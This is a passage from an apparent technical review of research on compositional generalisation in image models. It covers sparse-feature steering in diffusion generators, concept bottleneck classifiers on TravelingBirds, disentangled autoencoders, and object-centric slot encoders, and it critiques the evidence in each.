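The version with only the full prompt uses neither substitute from the theory, yet it achieves 89% to 98% of the full system's gain over Stable Diffusion 1.5 in these categories. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the encoder and the training.

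The sparsity penalty raised scores in the "global" and "other" categories by more than two points, but lowered them by 1.3 points for entities and 0.3 for relations. The paper concludes that both components help overall, but the two categories where scores fell are the closest to its theory. The standard deviations over three random seeds range from about 0.5 to 2.5 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

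The researchers also built a 4.8-billion-parameter version on a diffusion transformer. It scored 84.9, nearly the same as FLUX-schnell (84.8) and SANA 1.5 (84.7).

DPG-Bench tests whether a model can follow long prompts without controlling for whether similar scenes appeared in its training data, so none of these scores tests the composition theorem. A direct test would be to remove every picture of a peacock eating from the training set, then train one model with pictures of chickens eating rice and another without them. The theorem predicts that the first model can draw a peacock eating rice, but makes no prediction about the second.

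### Sparse features inside a trained generator

*Beyond the Black Box* looks for concepts that a generator has already learned. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's internal state using only a few features at a time from a long list. Kong and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of three denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, steps 899 (almost pure noise), 500, and 100 (near the end). They also applied the method to FLUX.1-schnell.

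They then searched for links between features at different steps with the PC algorithm. This is a standard method of causal discovery that checks which variables remain correlated after accounting for others. In the resulting graph for a cat, one feature at step 899 covers the whole face, one at step 500 covers the centre of the face, and two at step 100 cover the eyes and the mouth. To steer a feature, the researchers add it to the internal state *h* through the autoencoder's decoder *D*:

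$$h' = h + \lambda D(v)$$

Here *v* selects the feature and λ sets the steering strength. Steering the whole-face feature changed the cat's facial structure and fur, while steering the eye feature changed only the eyes.

Two broader measurements support this ordering from coarse to fine. The strongest feature at each step affected 53% of the picture at step 899, 30% at step 500 and 27% at step 100. Switching it off for 10,000 ordinary prompts changed the pictures by a perceptual distance of 0.220, 0.020 and 0.002 at those steps. The second measurement is less informative than it looks, because an early change has many more steps in which to grow, so almost any early disturbance would probably have a larger effect than a late one.

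The features give good control. In tests on removing nudity, steering cut the share of pictures flagged by a detector from 17.8% to 0.25% on one benchmark and from 98.7% to 0.66% on another. Ordinary prompts still worked as well as before. The paper claims the best results on all four benchmarks, but its table shows another method, MACE, ahead on one (0.70% against 1.05%) and several methods ahead on another. Seven competing methods also have identical scores on two different benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

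Steering at the right step also kept edited pictures closer to the originals. Similarity to the original was 0.93 when adding a tabby pattern to a cat, compared with 0.83 for sparse features without the hierarchy. It was 0.91 compared with 0.83 when adding mountains to a landscape, and 0.96 compared with 0.95 when replacing a rock with a tree stump. (The table marks lower similarity as better, but the text describes higher values as an advantage, which makes more sense.) Both methods use sparse features, so this gain comes from choosing the right step rather than from sparsity.

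Removing a concept everywhere and preserving a picture during an edit are both forms of control, but neither shows that a feature matches a real factor. In one of the paper's examples, a high-level feature contains everything about a dog, including the crown on its head. A separate feature at a later step lets the user edit the crown, but the high-level feature still combines the dog and the crown.

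### When the simplest graph is the right one

The theory behind these experiments relies on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. There is a good argument for this principle. In the photo library, a model could describe pictures by object and background, or by object and "usual setting". Suppose the background has three visible parts, such as waves, bubbles and blue light, and the object has one, its shape.

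- With object and background, the graph needs one link to the shape, three to the background's parts, and one for the correlation between object and background. That makes five.
- With object and usual setting, there is no correlation to represent, but each part of the background depends on both variables. The graph needs one link to the shape and six to the background's parts, which makes seven.

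Minimality correctly identifies the real factors. But if the background had only one visible part, both graphs would need three links, so minimality couldn't distinguish them.

The theorem in *Beyond the Black Box* requires every learned concept *Ẑ* to have no more causes than the real concept *Z* that it corresponds to:

$$n\left(\text{Pa}(\hat Z)\right) \le n\left(\text{Pa}(Z)\right)$$

Nobody knows the number on the right of the theorem's condition for real photographs. The autoencoder doesn't control the number on the left either, because it limits how many features are active at once, not how many links each one has. A feature that is active in only one picture in a thousand can still have links to hundreds of others. Kong and colleagues describe the limit on active features as an approximation to the condition.

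They also varied the limit and inspected how the graph for a cat's face changed. Loose limits produced dense graphs that were hard to interpret, and very strict ones left out too much to explain the face. This is a reasonable way to find a readable graph, but that graph may not be the true one.

### Two papers with opposite arrows

The two papers by Kong and colleagues disagree about how wholes relate to their parts. In *Learning by Analogy*, causation runs from the whole to the part, so "peacock" produces the beak and the tail. In *Beyond the Black Box*, it runs from the parts to the whole:

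$$\text{wheels} \rightarrow \text{bicycle} \leftarrow \text{frame}$$

The second graph is the selection model described earlier, in which whether an object is a bicycle depends on how its parts are arranged. Each paper proves component-wise identifiability under its own graph.

The proofs rest on different assumptions about the same kind of image, but they don't contradict each other because each result is proved only for a world with the assumed structure. *Learning by Analogy* requires the parts of an image to be independent once the level above them is known. *Beyond the Black Box* argues that models with this assumption can produce wheels detached from their frames.

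Suppose half the bicycles in the training pictures face left and half face right. The front wheel and the handlebars are then each on the left half the time. A model that placed them independently, given only the concept "bicycle", would put them at opposite ends in half its pictures. *Learning by Analogy* suggests adding levels for such cases, and a level with a variable for direction could fix this one. The selection model doesn't need the extra variable. Since both models can fit the same pictures, we can't tell from the pictures alone which way the causal arrows point.

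The direction of causation between a whole and its parts affects what a prompt means. If the whole causes its parts, asking for a bicycle can be an intervention that sets the whole, and the parts follow. If the parts cause the whole, setting "bicycle" would leave the wheels and frame as they were, just as setting someone's hair to grey leaves their age unchanged. The generator would instead have to select arrangements of parts that form a bicycle, which means sampling from p(image | caption), as ordinary diffusion models already do.

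The steering experiments can't settle the question because they only show causation inside the generator. A diffusion model forms the coarse layout before the details, so features at early steps will influence features at later ones regardless of how the wheels and frames in the photographs came to be arranged.

### Matching sparse features to named concepts

Researchers have to interpret an unlabelled feature after it is learned, usually by looking at the pictures that activate it most. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that these pictures often share several correlated attributes. It also shows that strengthening the "smiling" direction found by an earlier method, Asyrp, changes the person's hairstyle, identity and gender along with the smile.

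Their method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the internal state of a diffusion model with fixed weights. It then uses 1,000 real pictures per concept to learn a linear map from the sparse features to an edit, and keeps only the features with the largest weights for that concept. CLIP guides this training by comparing the edited picture with a description of the desired result, so CLIP's associations could affect the edit, as they can in labelled bottlenecks.

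Unlike the main papers on labelled bottlenecks, He and colleagues measure side effects. Their editing precision ratio divides the average change in the target attribute's classifier score by the average change in the other attributes' scores:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{other}}}$$

The table compares CASL with the best of five editing methods for each of four facial attributes.

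| Attribute | CASL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 (SwiftEdit) |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 (Concept Sliders) |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 (Asyrp) |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 (MasaCtrl) |

CASL leads on all four, but only its lead for smiling is large, and the reported spreads range from 0.6 to 2.3. It also didn't always keep the person recognisable. After edits to make people younger, its identity score was 0.39, compared with 0.65 for Concept Sliders.

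The ratio can hide a single strong association because it averages over all the other attributes. Suppose a test tracks 39 other attributes, and two methods each change the "smiling" score by 4. The first method also changes the gender score by 4 and the other 38 scores by 0.5 each, so its average side effect is 0.59 and its ratio is 6.8. The second changes all 39 scores by 1, so its ratio is 4. The first method gets the higher ratio even though it also turns men into women. Reporting the largest side effect beside the average would reveal this, and so would listing the direction of change for each attribute.

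CASL's experiments used image generators that don't take text prompts and produce only faces, churches or animals. They show that sparse features can make edits more precise, but they don't show whether those features help a model follow an unusual prompt.

CASL is also the only one of these systems from a separate research group. ConceptAligner, SmartCLIP, HierDiff and the hierarchical features all come from overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University and MBZUAI, so their similar conclusions about the value of sparsity aren't independent confirmation. An outside group could test ConceptAligner's central idea by training it twice with the same data, 64 text concepts and generator, once with the sparse mask and once with every link allowed. If the two versions performed equally well, the mask would not explain the system's lead.

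## Do explicit concepts hold up when correlations change?

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a correlation by training it on data where two concepts occur together and testing it on data where they don't. Most of these tests use classifiers, small networks that redraw simple shapes, or models that answer questions about pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about text-to-image generation. Labelled concepts helped a bird classifier cope with new backgrounds, and giving each object its own variable helped when training data or computation was limited. But small networks that received perfectly separated concepts still failed to draw many combinations missing from training. In the one comparison that varied both the type of representation and the variety of the training data, the variety of the data mattered more.

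### Birds on new backgrounds

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called TravelingBirds from photographs of 200 bird species. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, they gave each species its own randomly chosen type of background. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on forest paths. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds between species, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

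The study compared an ordinary classifier with three concept bottlenecks. Each bottleneck has a first stage that predicts 112 labelled concepts and a second stage that uses them to name the species. The independent version trains the second stage on the true concept labels, the sequential version trains it on the first stage's predictions, and the joint version trains both stages together.

| Classifier | Error on the original photographs | Error on TravelingBirds |
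|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The ordinary classifier was the most accurate on the original photographs and the least accurate on TravelingBirds. Koh and colleagues attribute this to several species sharing each concept, so that each concept appears against many backgrounds. If 40 of the 200 species have black wings, a network predicting black wings from the background would have to learn which 40 kinds of place go with them, which is harder than looking at the wings. A network could still use the background, because each species is paired with one kind of place and one set of concept labels. The bottlenecks may have done so to some extent, since their average concept error was about 7% on TravelingBirds, compared with 3% on the original photographs.

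The joint version was four points better than the independent one on the original photographs but no better on TravelingBirds. Some of its advantage may have come from leakage that stopped being useful when the backgrounds changed. The independent version's second stage can't learn to use leakage, because it trains only on true labels.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the concept labels. Koh and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicted the concepts as a side task, without passing everything through them. It had the lowest error on the original photographs, 16.2%, but they didn't report its error on TravelingBirds. If it had performed equally well on the new backgrounds, the labels would explain the improvement.

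*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes TravelingBirds as a toy experiment and says that an arbitrary set of concepts shouldn't be expected to make a classifier more robust. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) shows why the choice of concepts matters. It tested two kinds of bottleneck model on pictures of land birds and water birds. Both had concepts for the background as well as the bird, and both relied on the background. Retraining them with only the bird concepts raised their performance on the worst groups by between 0.06 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the background concepts' weights without retraining worked less well. In one model, it improved results for land birds on water by 0.40 but reduced them for water birds on water by 0.53, because the model had been using the water to recognise water birds.

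*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also finds no general gain in robustness when comparing a concept bottleneck with an ordinary classifier on birds and everyday objects, under both geometric changes and changes of meaning. The bottleneck did affect which changes caused problems.

An unfamiliar background is easier for a classifier to handle than for an image generator, because the classifier can ignore it. A generator asked for a cuckoo in a coffee shop has to draw both the bird and the shop. TravelingBirds is therefore good evidence that labelled concepts can make a classifier rely less on a correlation, but weak evidence that they would help a generator draw the unfamiliar scene.

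### Variables that absorb the correlation

When a model is trained without labels, its variables often reproduce correlations in the training data. Träuble and colleagues measured this with 4,260 autoencoders trained on simple rendered scenes. They correlated two factors by making a picture less likely to appear in training the further its values for those factors lay from a straight line. This likelihood followed a bell curve of width σ, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The other factors varied independently. For each pair of factors, the researchers then scored how hard it was to separate the two using the model's variables, with higher scores meaning more mixing.

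| Factors | Strong correlation (σ = 0.2) | Medium (σ = 0.4) | Weak (σ = 0.7) | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Median of the other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

When the correlation was strong, one variable typically followed the main trend, changing size and angle together, and another captured deviations from that trend. These resemble the rotated variables in the earlier example of size and brightness. The effect was smaller on the other two datasets, where the correlated pair scored 0.17 and 0.20 under strong correlation, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 for the other pairs.

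A few labels were enough to remove much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues identified the two mixed variables, used linear regression to predict the true size and angle from them, and replaced the variables with the predictions. With 100 labelled pictures, less than 0.02% of the dataset, the score for the strong correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15. Linear regression can fail for factors without a natural order, such as kinds of object, and they suggest a nonlinear method for those.

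Training on pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor worked better still, and often separated the factors perfectly. The pairs all preserved the correlation: when size changed within a pair, it changed only slightly, so that it still fit the angle. This is encouraging because it means a model can learn separate variables without seeing unusual combinations in training. But the method needs pairs in which everything else stays the same, and web data rarely provides them.

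A model whose variables mixed the real factors could still handle new combinations of them. Träuble and colleagues took a model trained on strongly correlated data and gave it pictures with sizes and angles that never occurred together in training, and it redrew them successfully. This test was easier than text-to-image generation in one respect, because the model was given the picture it had to redraw.

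### Separate inputs, familiar pictures

The reverse can also happen, with a network failing even though its concepts are perfectly separate. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained autoencoders on simple shapes and left out combinations in three ways:

- They left out one narrow combination of all the factors, such as ellipses of a certain size and rotation in the bottom-right corner.
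- They left out a whole range, such as all squares on the right side of the picture. The models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- They left out everything on the right side, so the models had to go beyond any position they had seen.

All the models could redraw the narrow combination, but all failed the other two tests, however well their variables separated the factors. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of every factor, and it failed in the same way. On coloured 3D objects, the models replaced a colour and shape pair missing from training with one they had seen, much like a generator that draws a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

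Better separation did change the type of error. When asked for a square on the right, models with mixed variables tended to draw a blob in the correct place. Models with more separate variables drew a cleaner picture, but of the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

In another task, the models had to combine factors explicitly, taking one property from a second picture and applying it to the first. They learned to do this, and their variables became highly separate. Their error (negative log-likelihood) was 37 in training and 14 on the missing narrow combination. It rose from 50 in training to 346 on a missing range, and from 32 to 19,139 on unseen positions.

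Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, examined how a decoder can go wrong with perfect inputs. Their networks received the horizontal position *x* and vertical position *y* of a blurred dot through separate inputs, and had to draw the dot. The training pictures covered a square ring, so the networks saw every value of *x* and of *y* but never a dot in the middle. When asked for one there, they drew several dots in the wrong places. If *G*(*x*, *y*) is the network's picture, the result was approximately

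$$G(x,y) \approx G(x,\bar y) + G(\bar x, y)$$

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are averages of the inputs seen in training. The network retrieved dots with the right horizontal position and dots with the right vertical position, and added them together. Liang and colleagues describe the rule with a similarity measure:

$$K = \kappa_x + \kappa_y - \kappa_x\kappa_y$$

κ*ₓ* is 1 if two dots have the same horizontal position and 0 otherwise, and κ*ᵧ* does the same for the vertical position. *K* is therefore 1 if either position matches. To draw a single dot in the right place, the network needs both positions to match, which the product κ*ₓ*κ*ᵧ* would require.

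The inputs started out separate, but the network's layers gradually mixed them again. Liang and colleagues report that networks needed little data to draw the missing dots when changes to the architecture or carefully chosen training pictures forced them to render each factor separately in pixels. A concept bottleneck does not force the layers after it to do this, so good concept variables alone may not be enough.

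These decoders are much simpler than current image generators, and not every generator fails as they did. In the CoInD experiments, an ordinary diffusion model that received every label at once drew nearly all the missing combinations of rendered 3D objects correctly, though these combinations may have been easier than the ones Montero and colleagues tested. However, Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models trained on blurred dots also drew several dots when asked for one in an unseen position.

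### When the encoder fails too

In *Lost in Latent Space*, a 2022 follow-up, Montero, Bowers and colleagues tested the encoder separately, because a model has to encode a picture correctly before it can redraw it. The encoder's variables were highly separate on familiar pictures. But when a square appeared on the right for the first time, the encoder often gave it values that belonged to a combination from training. Some of the failures therefore began in the encoder.

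The models usually got the position or colour of a new combination right but the shape wrong. For example, they might put an ellipse where the square should be, or a sphere of the right colour in place of a pill.

The same paper describes a larger comparison by Schott and colleagues, who tested 17 learning approaches. Some had moderate success on artificial datasets such as the coloured 3D objects, but performance dropped significantly on more realistic pictures and harder combinations.

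*Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports a similar failure in ordinary generative models, tested on combinations of colour and shape that were missing from training. On 3D objects, the colours were mostly right, but the baseline models often drew the shape that had accompanied the colour in training. The paper proposes separating the chosen factors to avoid this, and illustrates the result with randomly selected pictures.

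A text-to-image model doesn't have to recognise a square from its pixels, because the prompt names it. The encoder failures are therefore less relevant to it than the decoder failures, although a text encoder can introduce its own associations.

### A slot for each object

Object-centric models learn without labels to divide a picture among several vectors called slots, ideally one for each object. Slots can separate a fish from a desk, but they don't necessarily separate the fish's colour from its shape.

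*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tests a slot model on the kind of missing range that the autoencoders had failed to handle. In one test, the training data left out half the colours for a pill-shaped object, and in another, half the rotations of a heart. The slot model redrew the left-out combinations better than a model without slots, according to a summary of the results by Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*. However, the training data included every combination for the other objects.

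Kapl and colleagues made a more demanding comparison with large pretrained encoders. They rendered scenes of three to six objects and trained models to answer questions about them. In CLEVRTex, one of their three visual worlds, each object has a shape, a size and a material, which gives 192 possible objects. They reserved 20% of these objects for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of all 192, using 40,000 pictures each time.

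DINOv2, the pretrained encoder, represents a picture with 256 vectors. The object-centric version, DINOSAURv2, compresses these into seven slots. A second network uses the vectors to answer the questions. The table shows its accuracy on scenes made of unseen objects.

| Share of possible objects in training | DINOv2, small reader | DINOSAURv2, small reader | DINOv2, larger reader | DINOSAURv2, larger reader |
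|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots help most when the reading network is small. With the larger network, the ordinary encoder (DINOv2) scores higher than the slot model (DINOSAURv2) on the most varied data, and the two are almost equal on the least varied. The differences are smaller in the other two worlds, where DINOSAURv2's score relative to DINOv2's ranges from −0.3 to +1.6 points with the small network and from −3.5 to +0.4 points with the larger one.

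Having fewer vectors doesn't fully explain the slots' advantage. When Kapl and colleagues used a learned layer to reduce DINOv2's output to seven vectors, the small reader's accuracy on CLEVRTex fell by 1.2 to 4.8 points. They suggest that slots make information about each object easier to extract. Slots also save computation. In the easiest version of Super-CLEVR, another of the worlds, the ordinary encoder needed 1.5 times as much to match the slots' best score.

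That comparison counts only the computation used by the reading network. The object-centric encoders had trained on pictures from each dataset before the question-answering, which may have given them some advantage. More importantly, these models only interpret pictures, so the results suggest that slots could help a system recognise which objects are present, but they don't test whether a generator with slots can draw a new combination.

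### How much does varied data explain?

In the same experiment, more varied data affected accuracy more than slots did with the larger reader. With that reader, increasing the share of possible objects from 20% to 80%, while keeping the number of pictures the same, raised DINOv2's accuracy on CLEVRTex by 30 points and DINOSAURv2's by 27. Switching between the two encoders changed accuracy by at most 3 points with the larger reader and at most 12 with the small one.

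A structured representation can still partly make up for a lack of variety in the training data. With the small reader, DINOSAURv2 trained on 40% of the objects scored 71.1%, slightly higher than DINOv2 trained on 80% of them. This advantage disappeared with the larger reader.

Kapl and colleagues also gave a reading network the true properties of every object instead of a picture. It answered almost all the questions about unseen objects correctly after training on the most varied CLEVRTex data, but only about 80% at best after training on the least varied data. So even with perfect concept variables, the network needed training examples that showed them in different combinations.

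Adding more pictures of the same objects helped less than adding variety. In nearly every case, about 16,000 pictures from the most varied set were enough to match or beat the full 40,000 from the next most varied. Similarly, in the earlier strawberry example, more pictures of the same combinations didn't help. Kapl and colleagues cite Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, among others, for the view that larger datasets alone haven't solved the problem and that performance depends on how frequent and diverse the training examples are.

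Montero and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that a model might learn to recombine factors without separate variables if its training environment were rich enough. Varied data may also help a model find the right variables. The theory of Zheng and colleagues, for example, requires classes that differ in which concepts they have. In that case, variety and explicit concepts would work together. If an experiment introduced concept variables and more varied pictures at the same time, researchers could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

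This supports training text-to-image models on added pictures of fish in many settings, rather than more pictures of fish in water. Counterfactual Generative Networks, described earlier, create this variety by combining objects with random backgrounds. The evidence from Kapl and colleagues is indirect because their larger training sets covered more combinations of a few known properties, while web data has far more concepts and no dataset could include 80% of their combinations.

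### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from which combinations researchers leave out of training. The autoencoders of Träuble and colleagues could redraw unseen combinations, while those of Montero and colleagues mostly couldn't. But none of the correlated pairs that Träuble and colleagues studied involved an object's shape, the property that caused the most errors in *Lost in Latent Space*. A model may be able to enlarge an object seen from an unusual angle but still be unable to put a square in a new place.

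Supervision matters too. The bottlenecks in TravelingBirds learned from concept labels, and Träuble and colleagues got much better variables once they added labels or matched pairs. Most of the models in that study had neither, and given the impossibility theorem discussed earlier, there is little reason to expect such models to find the real factors. But labels can't explain every difference, because the decoder that received the true factors also failed.

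The change between training and testing also varies. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) distinguishes three ways in which a bottleneck classifier can fail:

1. A change in low-level appearance makes it misread the concepts.
2. The mix of concepts changes, and the rule that turns concepts into an answer no longer works.
3. The list of concepts omits something the answer depends on.

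TravelingBirds mainly tests for the first of these problems. It changes the background, but a cuckoo keeps the same wings and bill, so the rule for naming species still holds. A prompt for a fish on a desk is closer to the second problem, because the words identify both concepts clearly and the difficulty is in drawing them together. The bottleneck's success with birds therefore doesn't contradict the decoder's failure with squares, and the decoder's task is closer to text-to-image generation.
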